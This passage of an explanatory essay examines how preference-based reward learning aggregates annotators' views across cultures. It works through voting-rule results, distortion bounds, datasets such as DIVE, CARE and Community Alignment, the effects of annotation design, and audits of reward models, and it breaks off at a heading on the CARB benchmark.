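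Many of those answers are near-copies of each other, which can also shift the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble many others. This requires a measure of similarity, which cultures may also disagree about. For example, many Americans would consider a set of four plates and a set of five nearly the same present, but people from a culture where four is unlucky may not.

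Developers can also change the voting rule by how they prepare the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the result. The model then ranks outputs by how many of these contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, the meeting wins both its contests and the private answer wins one. This reproduces culture A's ranking exactly and puts culture B's last choice first.

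*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that seems to conflict with the Borda theorem. When each pair has only one labeller, RLHF follows the majority and ranks first any output that beats every other, but the "majority" for each pair is then a single person. In the example, if a random annotator labels each pair, the private answer wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, the meeting wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and each answer wins once in the remaining 24%. The result therefore applies to the labels in the dataset and does not ensure that the model follows the majority of the population.

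Real reward models also cannot score each output independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features cannot implement the Borda count in general. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model can rank one output below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the model may get a unanimous preference wrong if that preference depends on features that matter little for the other comparisons. At least in this simplified kind of model, then, even a preference that all cultures share may not be preserved.

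### Why the average reward needs to know who answered

The Borda count depends on how often an output wins, not on how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

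One remedy would be to rank outputs by the average of the groups' own rewards, so that a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. Shirali and colleagues argue for this ranking but prove that no method can learn it from anonymous labels.

The two sets of plates show why. Suppose 80% of annotators come from a culture with no taboo, where 65% choose the four plates, and 20% come from a culture with a strong taboo, where only 5% do. In the pooled data, 53% choose the four plates. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap in favour of the four plates is 0.62 in the larger group and −2.94 in the smaller. The weighted average is about −0.09, so the five plates have the higher average reward. Now suppose 53% of every group choose the four plates. The gap is then 0.12 in every group, so the four plates have the higher average reward. The anonymous data are the same in both cases, so any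 training method must produce the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong in one of them.

This happens because the formula flattens out at the extremes. Lowering a group's share from 5% to 1% requires a large change in its score gap, about 1.65, but the share falls by only four percentage points. Anonymous data contain only the average share, in which a very strong preference looks much like a fairly strong one.

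Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks outputs by average reward if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every output and are independent between outputs. Careless labelling may roughly meet these conditions, but a taboo on the number four does not, because it causes disagreement about sets of four and none about sets of five or six.

Shirali and colleagues chose the average partly because preference data do not determine most alternatives to it. One alternative, used by the MaxMin-RLHF training method, is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. But only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores have meaning, so if Japan is the worst-off group, a developer can change that by adding 100 to all of its scores. The same change does not affect how outputs rank by average score, because it raises every output's average by the same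 amount. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group must therefore decide how to compare scores across groups, which cannot be determined from the labels.

The average also treats a group that chooses the five plates 95% of the time as caring more than a group that chooses them 60% of the time. But someone may choose the five plates every time because the custom is clear to her, and still not mind much if a guest brings four. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases it is doubtful whether people have a reward function at all.

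Information about the annotators makes the average easier to learn. Even knowing which labels came from the same person helps, because a developer can then estimate how much preferences vary between people and partly correct for it. If every group labels every pair, the developer can recover the average exactly by training only on the pairs where all groups agree. Suppose group $u$ scores the first output in a pair higher than the second by $d_u$, which is negative if it prefers the second. The odds that the group chooses the first output are $e^{d_u}$. When all the groups agree, the odds that they chose the first output are the product of the groups' odds, $e^{\sum_u d_u}$. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns the sum of the gaps, which is the average gap multiplied by the number of groups.

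Training only on unanimous labels discards every label on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly on the labels cannot avoid this if there are more than three groups. In a test with three simulated groups that liked long, short and medium-length text, a reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of pairs, while one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. When disagreements are common, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores.

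### Majorities that go in circles

One could drop averages and require only that the score agree with the majority on every pair of answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, some score can do this if and only if the majority preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose that three cultures of equal size rank three answers from best to worst, the first as 1, 2, 3, the second as 2, 3, 1, and the third as 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of people then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A score would have to satisfy $r(1) > r(2) > r(3) > r(1)$, which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put the answers in a single order, and any score that decreases along that order agrees with every majority.

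Everyone in this example has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up. A cycle requires at least three groups. If there are two cultures of unequal size and everyone within each agrees, the majority always shares the larger culture's preference, so no cycle can form. A score that matches every majority preference then reproduces the larger culture's ranking, so the absence of cycles does not mean that a score represents everyone.

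Liu and colleagues also found that, with three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. If at least three annotators each draw a ranking at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds whether the rankings are equally likely or lean towards some answers, within limits.

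Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences fully. This is correct for random rankings, but real annotators agree on much. Most would rank a helpful answer above gibberish, for instance, and such agreement makes cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, less likely. A cycle may also be harmless. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, so a score can still put the most preferred answer first.

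Methods that do not use a score can handle cycles. Nash learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts how often people prefer one output to another, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. When a cycle leaves no overall winner, the policy varies its answers, which Liu and colleagues see as a way to preserve minority preferences. But if a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the policy always gives that answer, however large the minority, unless a penalty keeps it close to the original model. In the example of the manager's mistake, the policy would always recommend the meeting, which is culture B's last choice.

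### How far average satisfaction can fall

Anonymous comparisons do not reveal which output has the highest average reward, so a method that relies on them may choose a worse one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse using distortion, which is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. A method's distortion is this ratio for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

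Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utility for an output lies between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(z)))$. The number $\beta$ describes how consistently people choose the output they like better. When one output is worth 1 to someone and the other is worth 0, she chooses the better one 73% of the time if $\beta=1$ and 99.3% of the time if $\beta=5$. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

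$$d(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$ and 2.53 for $\beta=5$. More consistent annotators make things worse because people waver more when they care less, so inconsistency contains information about the strength of their preferences. When everyone is consistent, weak and strong preferences produce the same labels.

Gölz and colleagues prove the limit by constructing a population in which a small minority values one output at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority gets a little utility from every output except that one. They choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits 50–50. The minority's favourite has the highest average utility, but the data don't distinguish it from the other outputs.

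Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, $d(\beta)$, and RLHF does worse. Without a drift penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most $d(\beta)^2$, which is 1.17 for $\beta=1$ and 6.42 for $\beta=5$. For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$. With a limit on drift, which is closer to how developers use RLHF, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

The exponential case involves three outputs. Nearly everyone likes output $c$ best, and almost all the comparisons are against $c$, but the original model hardly ever produces it and the limit on drift keeps it rare. The policy must in effect choose between $a$, which the majority likes a little, and $b$, which only a tiny minority likes. Both usually lose to $c$, but $b$ loses slightly less often because of the minority's votes, so it gets a higher score than $a$ and the policy produces it almost all the time.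 Pooled training can therefore favour a tiny minority over everyone else.

This construction requires the compared outputs to differ greatly from what the original model tends to produce, which could happen when a developer applies a reward model trained on other models' outputs. When the compared outputs come from the original model itself, Gölz and colleagues know that the distortion can reach about $\beta$ but leave open whether it can go higher. All these figures are for the worst possible population, and ordinary populations may do much better. Opinion on RLHF remains divided, and a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, defends it.

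Distortion can be low for the whole population but high for a particular culture. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore sought a guarantee for every group at once. Their method uses each person's group memberships both in training and when the policy generates answers, so it is not culture-blind. In their simplest example, half of all users value only one output and the other half value only another. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while a policy given each user's group can achieve 1.

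The method needs only one comparison per person and trains one policy for all the groups, which may overlap. A user can count as Brazilian, as a Portuguese speaker and as a person under 30 without the developer training a separate policy for each combination. With enough data, the distortion within every group falls to $d(\beta)$ or lower, relative to the best single fixed policy for that group. Adding groups requires little extra data unless the groups are small. To reach the same accuracy, a group with 1% of the users requires about 50 times as many comparisons in total as a group with 50% of the users.

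The benefit depends on how well group membership predicts what people prefer. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite output and the policy is free to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. No method can guarantee a distortion below $d(\beta)$ if membership is unrelated to preferences. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Country may predict preferences less well than the groups in that test, because people within a country often disagree about which output is best.

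## How annotation choices shape what the model learns

The results on pooled training assume that we know how many people in each group prefer each output. A developer has to measure this with an annotation task, and the answer depends on who the annotators are, what instructions and scale they are given, which outputs they see and how the developer merges their labels. Two developers who make these choices differently could survey the same population and train reward models that rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

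### Recruiting the annotators

Some developers use AI models instead of human annotators, as in CRISP and in CARB, a cross-cultural test of text reward models. Those who recruit people have to decide whom to recruit. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured how much that choice affects judgements of AI-generated images.

The DIVE dataset contains ratings by 637 people from Prolific. They fall into 30 groups of about 21 people, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. Many of the prompts sound harmless but can lead to a harmful picture. For example, "a group of typical scientists" may produce a biased image, such as one in which everyone has the same skin colour.

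Overall agreement was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The team chose the images partly for disagreement, so this figure is not typical of AI-generated images. Each image already had six verdicts from an earlier project, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained to apply a safety policy. The team prioritized images whose verdicts were evenly split.

Participants scored how harmful they personally found each image from 0 to 4. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. The three age groups hardly differed. Scores still overlapped a lot between groups. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

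Grouping raters by both race and age revealed differences that did not show up when they were grouped by race alone. Agreement among Black raters was 1.12 times their agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 but only 1.06 for those aged 44 or over. For comparison, the highest ratio for any region in D3CODE, the dataset of offensive comments, was 1.36. A developer who recruits enough Black raters, but mostly from one age range, could therefore get quite different labels from one who recruits across all ages.

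To see how this would affect a finished dataset, Rastogi and colleagues simulated a common procedure, in which a developer averages five ratings and labels an image unsafe if the average exceeds a threshold. They looked for images that five raters from one group would probably flag and five raters from outside it would probably pass. They found 24 to 28 such images for each of three groups, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, among the 450 images that concerned bias. A safety classifier trained on one group's labels would therefore learn to label only about 6% of these images differently from one trained on outsiders' labels, even though the images came from a set selected for disagreement.

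DIVE groups its annotators by demographics rather than nationality. All of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. The ethnic categories are also broad, since "East Asian" includes people who described themselves as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians. A Korean and an Iranian living in London would be in the same group. DIVE is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters even within two countries, but it doesn't measure how people in Seoul or Tehran would judge the images.

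Rastogi and colleagues also compared their participants with the policy-trained raters. By majority vote, the policy raters called 24% of the images unsafe, and they and two automated safety classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 images about bias. Participants often considered such images harmful, and the team concludes that standard safety evaluations may miss some harms. But part of the contrast comes from how the team selected images. In the earlier project, the share that the policy raters called unsafe was about 53%. It is lower in DIVE because the team left out most of the images that everyone had agreed were unsafe and kept many that only the submitter had objected to. The team also did not know the policy raters' demographics, so it could not separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds.

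A developer who uses an existing dataset inherits its choice of annotators. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whose judgements two such datasets match. They took 300 everyday situations from Social Chemistry, a dataset about socially acceptable behaviour, and 300 statements from Dynahate, a dataset about hate speech. Volunteers from 87 countries judged them again on a website, and the team correlated each demographic group's average judgements with the original labels.

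For Social Chemistry, the correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for a group of countries labelled "African Islamic" and 0.45 for Latin America. Santy and colleagues conclude that both Social Chemistry and Dynahate align mainly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. They also note that each dataset tends to match its own annotators, who were largely White American women for Social Chemistry and mostly young British women for Dynahate.

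Unequal group sizes make the geographical pattern hard to interpret. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 judgements per situation from Social Chemistry, and every other group supplied fewer than three. Averaging 28 judgements smooths out individual quirks that would otherwise lower a group's correlation with the dataset. Agreement among people from English-speaking countries was about 0.5. If that is the reliability of one judgement, the standard correction for reliability implies that a large group's score of 0.76 would fall to about 0.55 with only one judgement per situation, which is almost exactly what the "African Islamic" group scored. But the countries labelled "Confucian" scored 0.75 with fewer than two judgements per situation, so they matched this largely American dataset very well.

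The evidence from Dynahate is somewhat stronger. The same correction predicts a correlation of about 0.47 for a small group that matched the dataset as closely as English-speaking countries did. Seven of the eight other groups scored lower, between 0.32 and 0.40.

### What the instructions ask for

The DIVE participants also rated how harmful other people would find each image. On this question, the gap between Black and White raters' average scores fell from 0.43 to 0.20, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. The people, images and scale were the same, so a developer who trained a model on the answers about others would conclude that the groups disagree about half as much.

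Perhaps when raters answer about others, they draw on a shared idea of what gives offence, even if their own reactions differ. In that case, the second question comes closer to measuring a norm, and the first to measuring a personal reaction. A developer needs to know which one the product requires. The second question also doesn't specify who the others are. A rater in Leeds may have pictured other people in Leeds, which would not help a developer whose users live in Lagos.

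Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues make a related distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, so the labels work like a survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a rulebook that states one belief, whether or not they share it. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets do neither consistently, because their creators acknowledge annotators' subjectivity but do not manage it. If two annotators disagree in such a dataset, one may have applied her own standard while the other guessed at the developer's.

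When annotators give their own views, a difference between countries may be what the developer wants to learn, but when they apply a rulebook, the same difference suggests that someone misread a rule or that the rule is vague. Recruiting people from more countries will not make a rulebook dataset represent more cultures' values, because its annotators are asked to set their own values aside. Their cultural knowledge can still help them apply a rule, such as one against recommending unlucky presents, but the rulebook's writers decide whether to include such a rule.

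*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends rulebooks for annotators in content moderation, where a platform has to apply one policy to everybody. But according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators rarely record which guideline they relied on for each item, so a developer who later changes one rule cannot tell which labels to revise.

Two datasets meant to help language models serve different cultures gave annotators very different instructions. One is Community Alignment, a preference dataset built by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Its instructions to annotators, headed "Personal Opinion Only", were to rank answers by their own preferences, values and interests and to disregard what the company or other people might value.

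The other dataset is CARE, for which Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, mostly about the cultures where those languages are spoken. Native speakers ranked answers from nine language models and rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers describe the ratings as showing how well an answer fits native speakers' cultural expectations. But they told annotators to consider accuracy, relevance and detail, to rely on a reference answer, and to score any answer containing wrong information below 6.

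Suppose a Japanese annotator knows that four is considered unlucky but does not care. If asked for her personal opinion, she may prefer a chatbot that recommends four plates as a gift because they are prettier. Under CARE's instructions, she should mark the same recommendation as wrong if the reference answer warns against giving presents in fours. Her two labels would contradict each other even though she followed both sets of instructions.

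The instructions also help explain why CARE's annotators agreed so well. Agreement between the original annotators and additional ones ranged from 0.84 for the Chinese questions to 0.92 for the Japanese ones, compared with 0.24 in DIVE on the same kind of scale. The material also differs, because CARE's answers came from nine models of very different quality and some were plainly better than others. But two people who have the same reference answer can agree on a rating without sharing any tastes, so the high agreement is weak evidence that Japanese people want the same thing from a chatbot.

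CARE also drew its original ratings from only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers. That may be enough for factual questions, because one well-informed person can correct a mistake about a festival or a proverb. Training on CARE improved the models' average scores for all three cultures, by up to 29%. But an AI judge assigned those scores by comparing each answer with a human reference, so they mostly measure gains in cultural knowledge, not whether people from each culture would choose the model's answers.

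### How people use the scale

Ratings differ partly because people use scales differently. Some readily give the highest and lowest marks, while others stay near the middle. These habits, which survey researchers call response styles, can differ on average between countries, so a developer who compares raw ratings may see a cultural disagreement where there is none.

Suppose an annotator in country A and one in country B have the same opinion of three answers. Both rate the answers on a slider from 1 to 100, but the annotator in B stays closer to the middle. The last two columns show the ratings they would give on a five-point scale if each point covered 20 points of the slider.

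| Answer | A, slider | B, slider | A, five points | B, five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 70 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 80 | 65 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 20 | 35 | 1 | 2 |

Judging by the slider ratings, people in country A like X much more than people in country B do, and dislike Z more strongly. If the developer counts every answer rated above 75 as good, X and Y are good in A and nothing is good in B. The distortion is worse if each annotator rates only some of the answers. Suppose A's annotator rates Y at 80 and B's annotator rates X at 70. If the developer turns these two ratings into a preference pair, the pair will record Y as better than X, which neither annotator believes.

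Comparing ratings by the same person avoids this error and also cancels out differences in how strict annotators are overall. Both annotators rank X above Y and Y above Z, so they produce identical preference pairs.

Comparisons derived from ratings still depend partly on the scale. On the five-point scale, the annotator in B gives X and Y the same mark, so the developer loses a preference that the slider would have recorded. Many developers would also discard pairs with nearly equal ratings, since those labels are the noisiest. A rule that requires a gap of at least 10 points keeps A's preference for X over Y but drops B's. Country A would then supply more of the training pairs and have more influence on the model because its annotators use more of the scale. Asking people directly which answer they prefer avoids both problems.

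Another remedy is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. In the example, this makes the two annotators' ratings identical. But it would do the same if the annotator in B really cared less about the differences between the answers. Standardising therefore assumes that everyone cares equally, and the ratings cannot show whether that is true.

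Asking raters a different question on the same scale can help distinguish their opinions from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. If Black participants in DIVE had simply tended to choose higher numbers than White participants, the gap between them should have been about as large when they rated harm to others. It was half as large, so that tendency probably does not explain all of the original gap.

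AI judges have response styles too. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o's ratings and those of native speakers, but the native speakers tended to avoid 1 and 10. Their top marks were mostly 9s, while GPT-4o gave 9s and 10s about equally often. A high correlation can occur despite this difference because it measures whether ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are the same. A developer who kept only answers rated 10 would keep many more using GPT-4o's ratings than using the native speakers'.

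### Which answers the annotators see

Labels cannot show how annotators feel about the number four if every suggested present comes in fours, and the same can happen with values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the labels cannot show which users would have wanted a religious one.

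The Bradley-Terry formula shows why no amount of labelling can make up for this. Suppose the reward model scores each answer by how helpful it is, $h$, and how much it appeals to faith, $t$, with a weight on each:

$$r(x,y) = w_h\,h(y) + w_t\,t(y).$$

Training uses only the difference between two scores,

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = w_h\,\big(h(y_1)-h(y_2)\big) + w_t\,\big(t(y_1)-t(y_2)\big).$$

If no answer appeals to faith, $t$ is zero for both answers in each pair and the last term disappears. The loss then doesn't depend on $w_t$, so no number of labels from devout annotators would change that weight. A real reward model may still tend to favour or penalise religious answers. It could get that tendency from other prompts or from the language model it started as, but not from these annotators' labels.

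To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared what people want with what models produce. They surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 prompts in a local language, drawn from a set of 60 everyday ones such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. For each prompt, they chose among four answers. One was the default answer of the language model Llama-3.3-70B, and the team had selected the other three to express different values.

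Most of the answer sets varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists derived from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy and tolerance. Each of these sets contained one answer from each end of its dimension and one balanced answer. The team scored a participant's choices as 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, then averaged the scores.

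In every country, most people's averages were near the middle, but many people leaned towards each combination of values. The countries looked much alike. The two dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not do so for these prompts. The team suggests that the prompts were too ordinary and unpolitical to bring out those differences.

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge the values in their answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had averages at least as high as the lowest-scoring model's on both dimensions.

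The 41% excludes every occasion on which a participant chose Llama's default answer, so it doesn't measure how many people like what the models write. Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. The team had a good reason to exclude these choices, since the default usually resembled one of the other answers in its values and would have skewed the averages. Still, many people whose averages fall outside the models' range evidently often liked a model's ordinary answer, though they may have chosen it for its style or usefulness rather than its values. Models also leaned less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

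How often a set of candidate answers contains each kind of answer matters more to someone building a preference dataset. Developers usually generate the candidates independently, by running the same model several times with some randomness. Averaged across the models, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. For example, when asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its answers with "Of course!" Making the models more random did not reliably help, because varied wording can express the same values.

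Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which means generating candidates so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by prompting a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". With this prompt, one of GPT-4o's answers about procrastination suggested talking through the task, and another warned that chatting might be another way to delay. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

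Independent sampling could in principle reach the same coverage with more answers. If each answer has the same small chance $p$ of being traditional, four answers include at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^4$. If that probability is 0.15, $p$ is about 4%. To reach 60%, a developer would then need 23 answers per prompt, far more than annotators could comfortably compare. The real number would probably be higher, since for some prompts a model may almost never produce a traditional answer.

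The team next tested whether better candidates lead to better learning. It took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama. GPT-4o was the annotator and always chose the answer that best expressed one value, such as tradition. Because the annotator never changed, any difference in the results had to come from the candidates. The team then trained two Llama models on the labels using four methods and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the untrained models.

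One of the methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself without training a separate reward model. When the smaller Llama model learned to favour traditional values this way, it beat its untrained version 49% of the time with independent answers and 56% with PRISM's original answers, where 50% would mean no change. With negatively correlated answers, it won 81% of the time. Across all values, methods and models, negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. PRISM's answers did better in the remaining case, which used examples in the prompt to steer the smaller model towards survival values.

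This is strong evidence that the usual candidate sets can prevent a model from learning a preference that the annotator holds and expresses consistently. It is weaker evidence that negatively correlated sampling solves the problem in general, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested it only on the same two dimensions. The method also depends on which differences the generating model produces when asked for answers with diverse values. It may offer a religious answer and a secular one about grief, but never vary the number of plates when asked about housewarming presents. A developer who wants to learn about a particular custom may have to write some of the candidates by hand.

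Community Alignment applies the method on a large scale. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries as the survey participants, though they were different people. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

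Even with this effort, the team could not recruit annotators who matched the population. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the team checked the annotators' written explanations in English. This excluded Hindi speakers who know no English, for example, though they may well have tastes that the candidate answers would now reveal. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. The team therefore also released a smaller selection of 2,215 annotators who roughly match each country by age, gender and ethnicity, though not by education.

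### Merging the labels

When several people judge the same outputs, the developer has to decide what to do with their disagreements. Suppose five annotators rate each of the two suggested presents from 1 to 10. Three come from country A, which has no taboo about the number four, and two from country B, which has one.

| Annotator | Country | Four plates | Five plates | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
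| 1 | A | 7 | 6 | four |
| 2 | A | 8 | 7 | four |
| 3 | A | 6 | 5 | four |
| 4 | B | 2 | 8 | five |
| 5 | B | 3 | 7 | five |
| Average | | 5.2 | 6.6 | |

With a majority vote, the four plates win three to two. If the developer keeps only this result, the dataset contains one preference pair in which the four plates are labeled better, just as it would if all five annotators had agreed. Training on that pair alone would keep widening the score gap, because the loss continues to fall as the gap grows.

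With averaging, the five plates win by 6.6 to 5.2 because averaging counts the strength of preferences. The three people in country A mildly prefer the four plates, while the two in country B strongly prefer the five. The result also depends on how people use the scale. If the two annotators in country B held the same opinions but stayed near the middle of the scale, giving the four plates a 5 and the five plates a 6, the four plates would win by 6.2 to 6.0.

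Keeping all five labels as separate preference pairs gives a third result. After Bradley-Terry training, the model still ranks the four plates first, but its score for them is only about 0.41 higher, which corresponds to the 60% of annotators who chose them. If the developer also records each annotator's country, a culture-conditioned model can learn that everyone from A chose the four plates and everyone from B chose the five.

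Merging ratings causes similar trouble for a classifier. Suppose a present counts as acceptable if its rating is 5 or more. The four plates pass both by majority vote and on average, with 5.2. Yet both people from country B considered them clearly unacceptable, and nobody gave a rating of 5.

Developers often merge labels because they regard disagreement as error. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, describe this as the conventional treatment of subjective labels. A majority vote removes a minority culture's judgement as readily as a careless mistake, and nobody can tell from the resulting dataset which it removed. Filtering has a similar effect. For example, NORMVIZ, the test of image models, keeps only items on which a majority of annotators agree.

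Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran wrote about alternatives to the majority vote in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022). Santy and colleagues cite their work in urging researchers to publish each annotator's labels instead of forcing a single answer. The main advantage is that a developer can merge separate labels later, by whichever rule suits the product, but can't recover the five ratings from a majority vote. In the example, a developer who kept the whole table could still train a model for country B.

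Separate labels are informative about disagreement only if enough people judge the same item. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of datasets and methods that preserve annotators' differing views, cites an earlier review's conclusion that large numbers of judgements per item are essential. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so it can show that two people have different tastes in general but rarely how they would judge the same answers. Community Alignment clearly improves on this, with at least ten annotators for 2,582 of its prompts. However, when opinion is evenly split, a share estimated from ten people still has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

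## How existing text reward models score across cultures

Developers often download a reward model instead of training their own, and they may know little about who labelled its data. They can test it by giving it texts and recording the scores. Some tests treat the scores as opinions and compare them with the opinions of groups of people. Others use questions with a right answer and count how often the model scores that answer highest.

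### Whose opinions the scores resemble

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, ran seven open reward models on opinion surveys. The main source was a set of 493 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans from 60 demographic groups. Elle gave each model a question together with one possible answer at a time, then converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

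$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With three answers that score 0, 1 and 2, the shares are 9%, 24% and 67%. Elle then compared these shares with the shares of a group's members who chose each answer:

$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{d\big(P_{\text{model}}(q),\,P_{\text{group}}(q)\big)}{d_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two sets of shares, and $d_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, so the alignment $A$ runs from 0 to 1. When the answers form a scale, such as "definitely" to "definitely not", $d$ is smaller if the model's shares fall on answers only a step away from the group's.

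Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. Elle also used PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, where alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model. But a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model ranks answers as people do. If the three scores above were 0, 2 and 4, the top answer's share would rise from 67% to 87%, but the ranking and the answer picked by best-of-N selection would stay the same. A model whose scores are close together therefore produces shares like those of a divided public, whichever answer it ranks first.

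The ranking of groups was more consistent across models. Elle ranked the groups by how well each model matched them, then correlated the rankings between models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the Pew questions, the average correlation was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens versus non-citizens. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were less well matched to people with strong political ideologies and some religious groups.

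Elle concludes that reward models systematically favour some groups' opinions, but part of the pattern may reflect how much each group's members agree with each other. A model that gives all four answers to a question the same score, and so a 25% share each, will match a group whose members are split among the answers better than a group in which 80% choose the same one. People with strong ideologies probably agree with each other more than members of most groups do, so a model that gives all answers similar scores would match them poorly. Comparing each reward model with one that scores every answer equally would show how much of the ranking this explains.

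The Pew questions also provide little evidence about cultures outside the United States. PRISM includes world regions, but some of its regional groups are small. Results for PRISM's groups also agreed less across models, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

Elle then tried three ways of telling the models whose opinion to give, such as adding a description of a person from the target group. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the added text. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and a model not trained on labels tied to a group is unlikely to use such a description. The result doesn't show that training with group information would fail.

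*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (2025) also finds that reward models agree with some demographic groups more than others, and proposes a method for reducing the gaps. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, since a model can narrow it by agreeing less with the group it agreed with most.

### Cultural knowledge: the CARB benchmark

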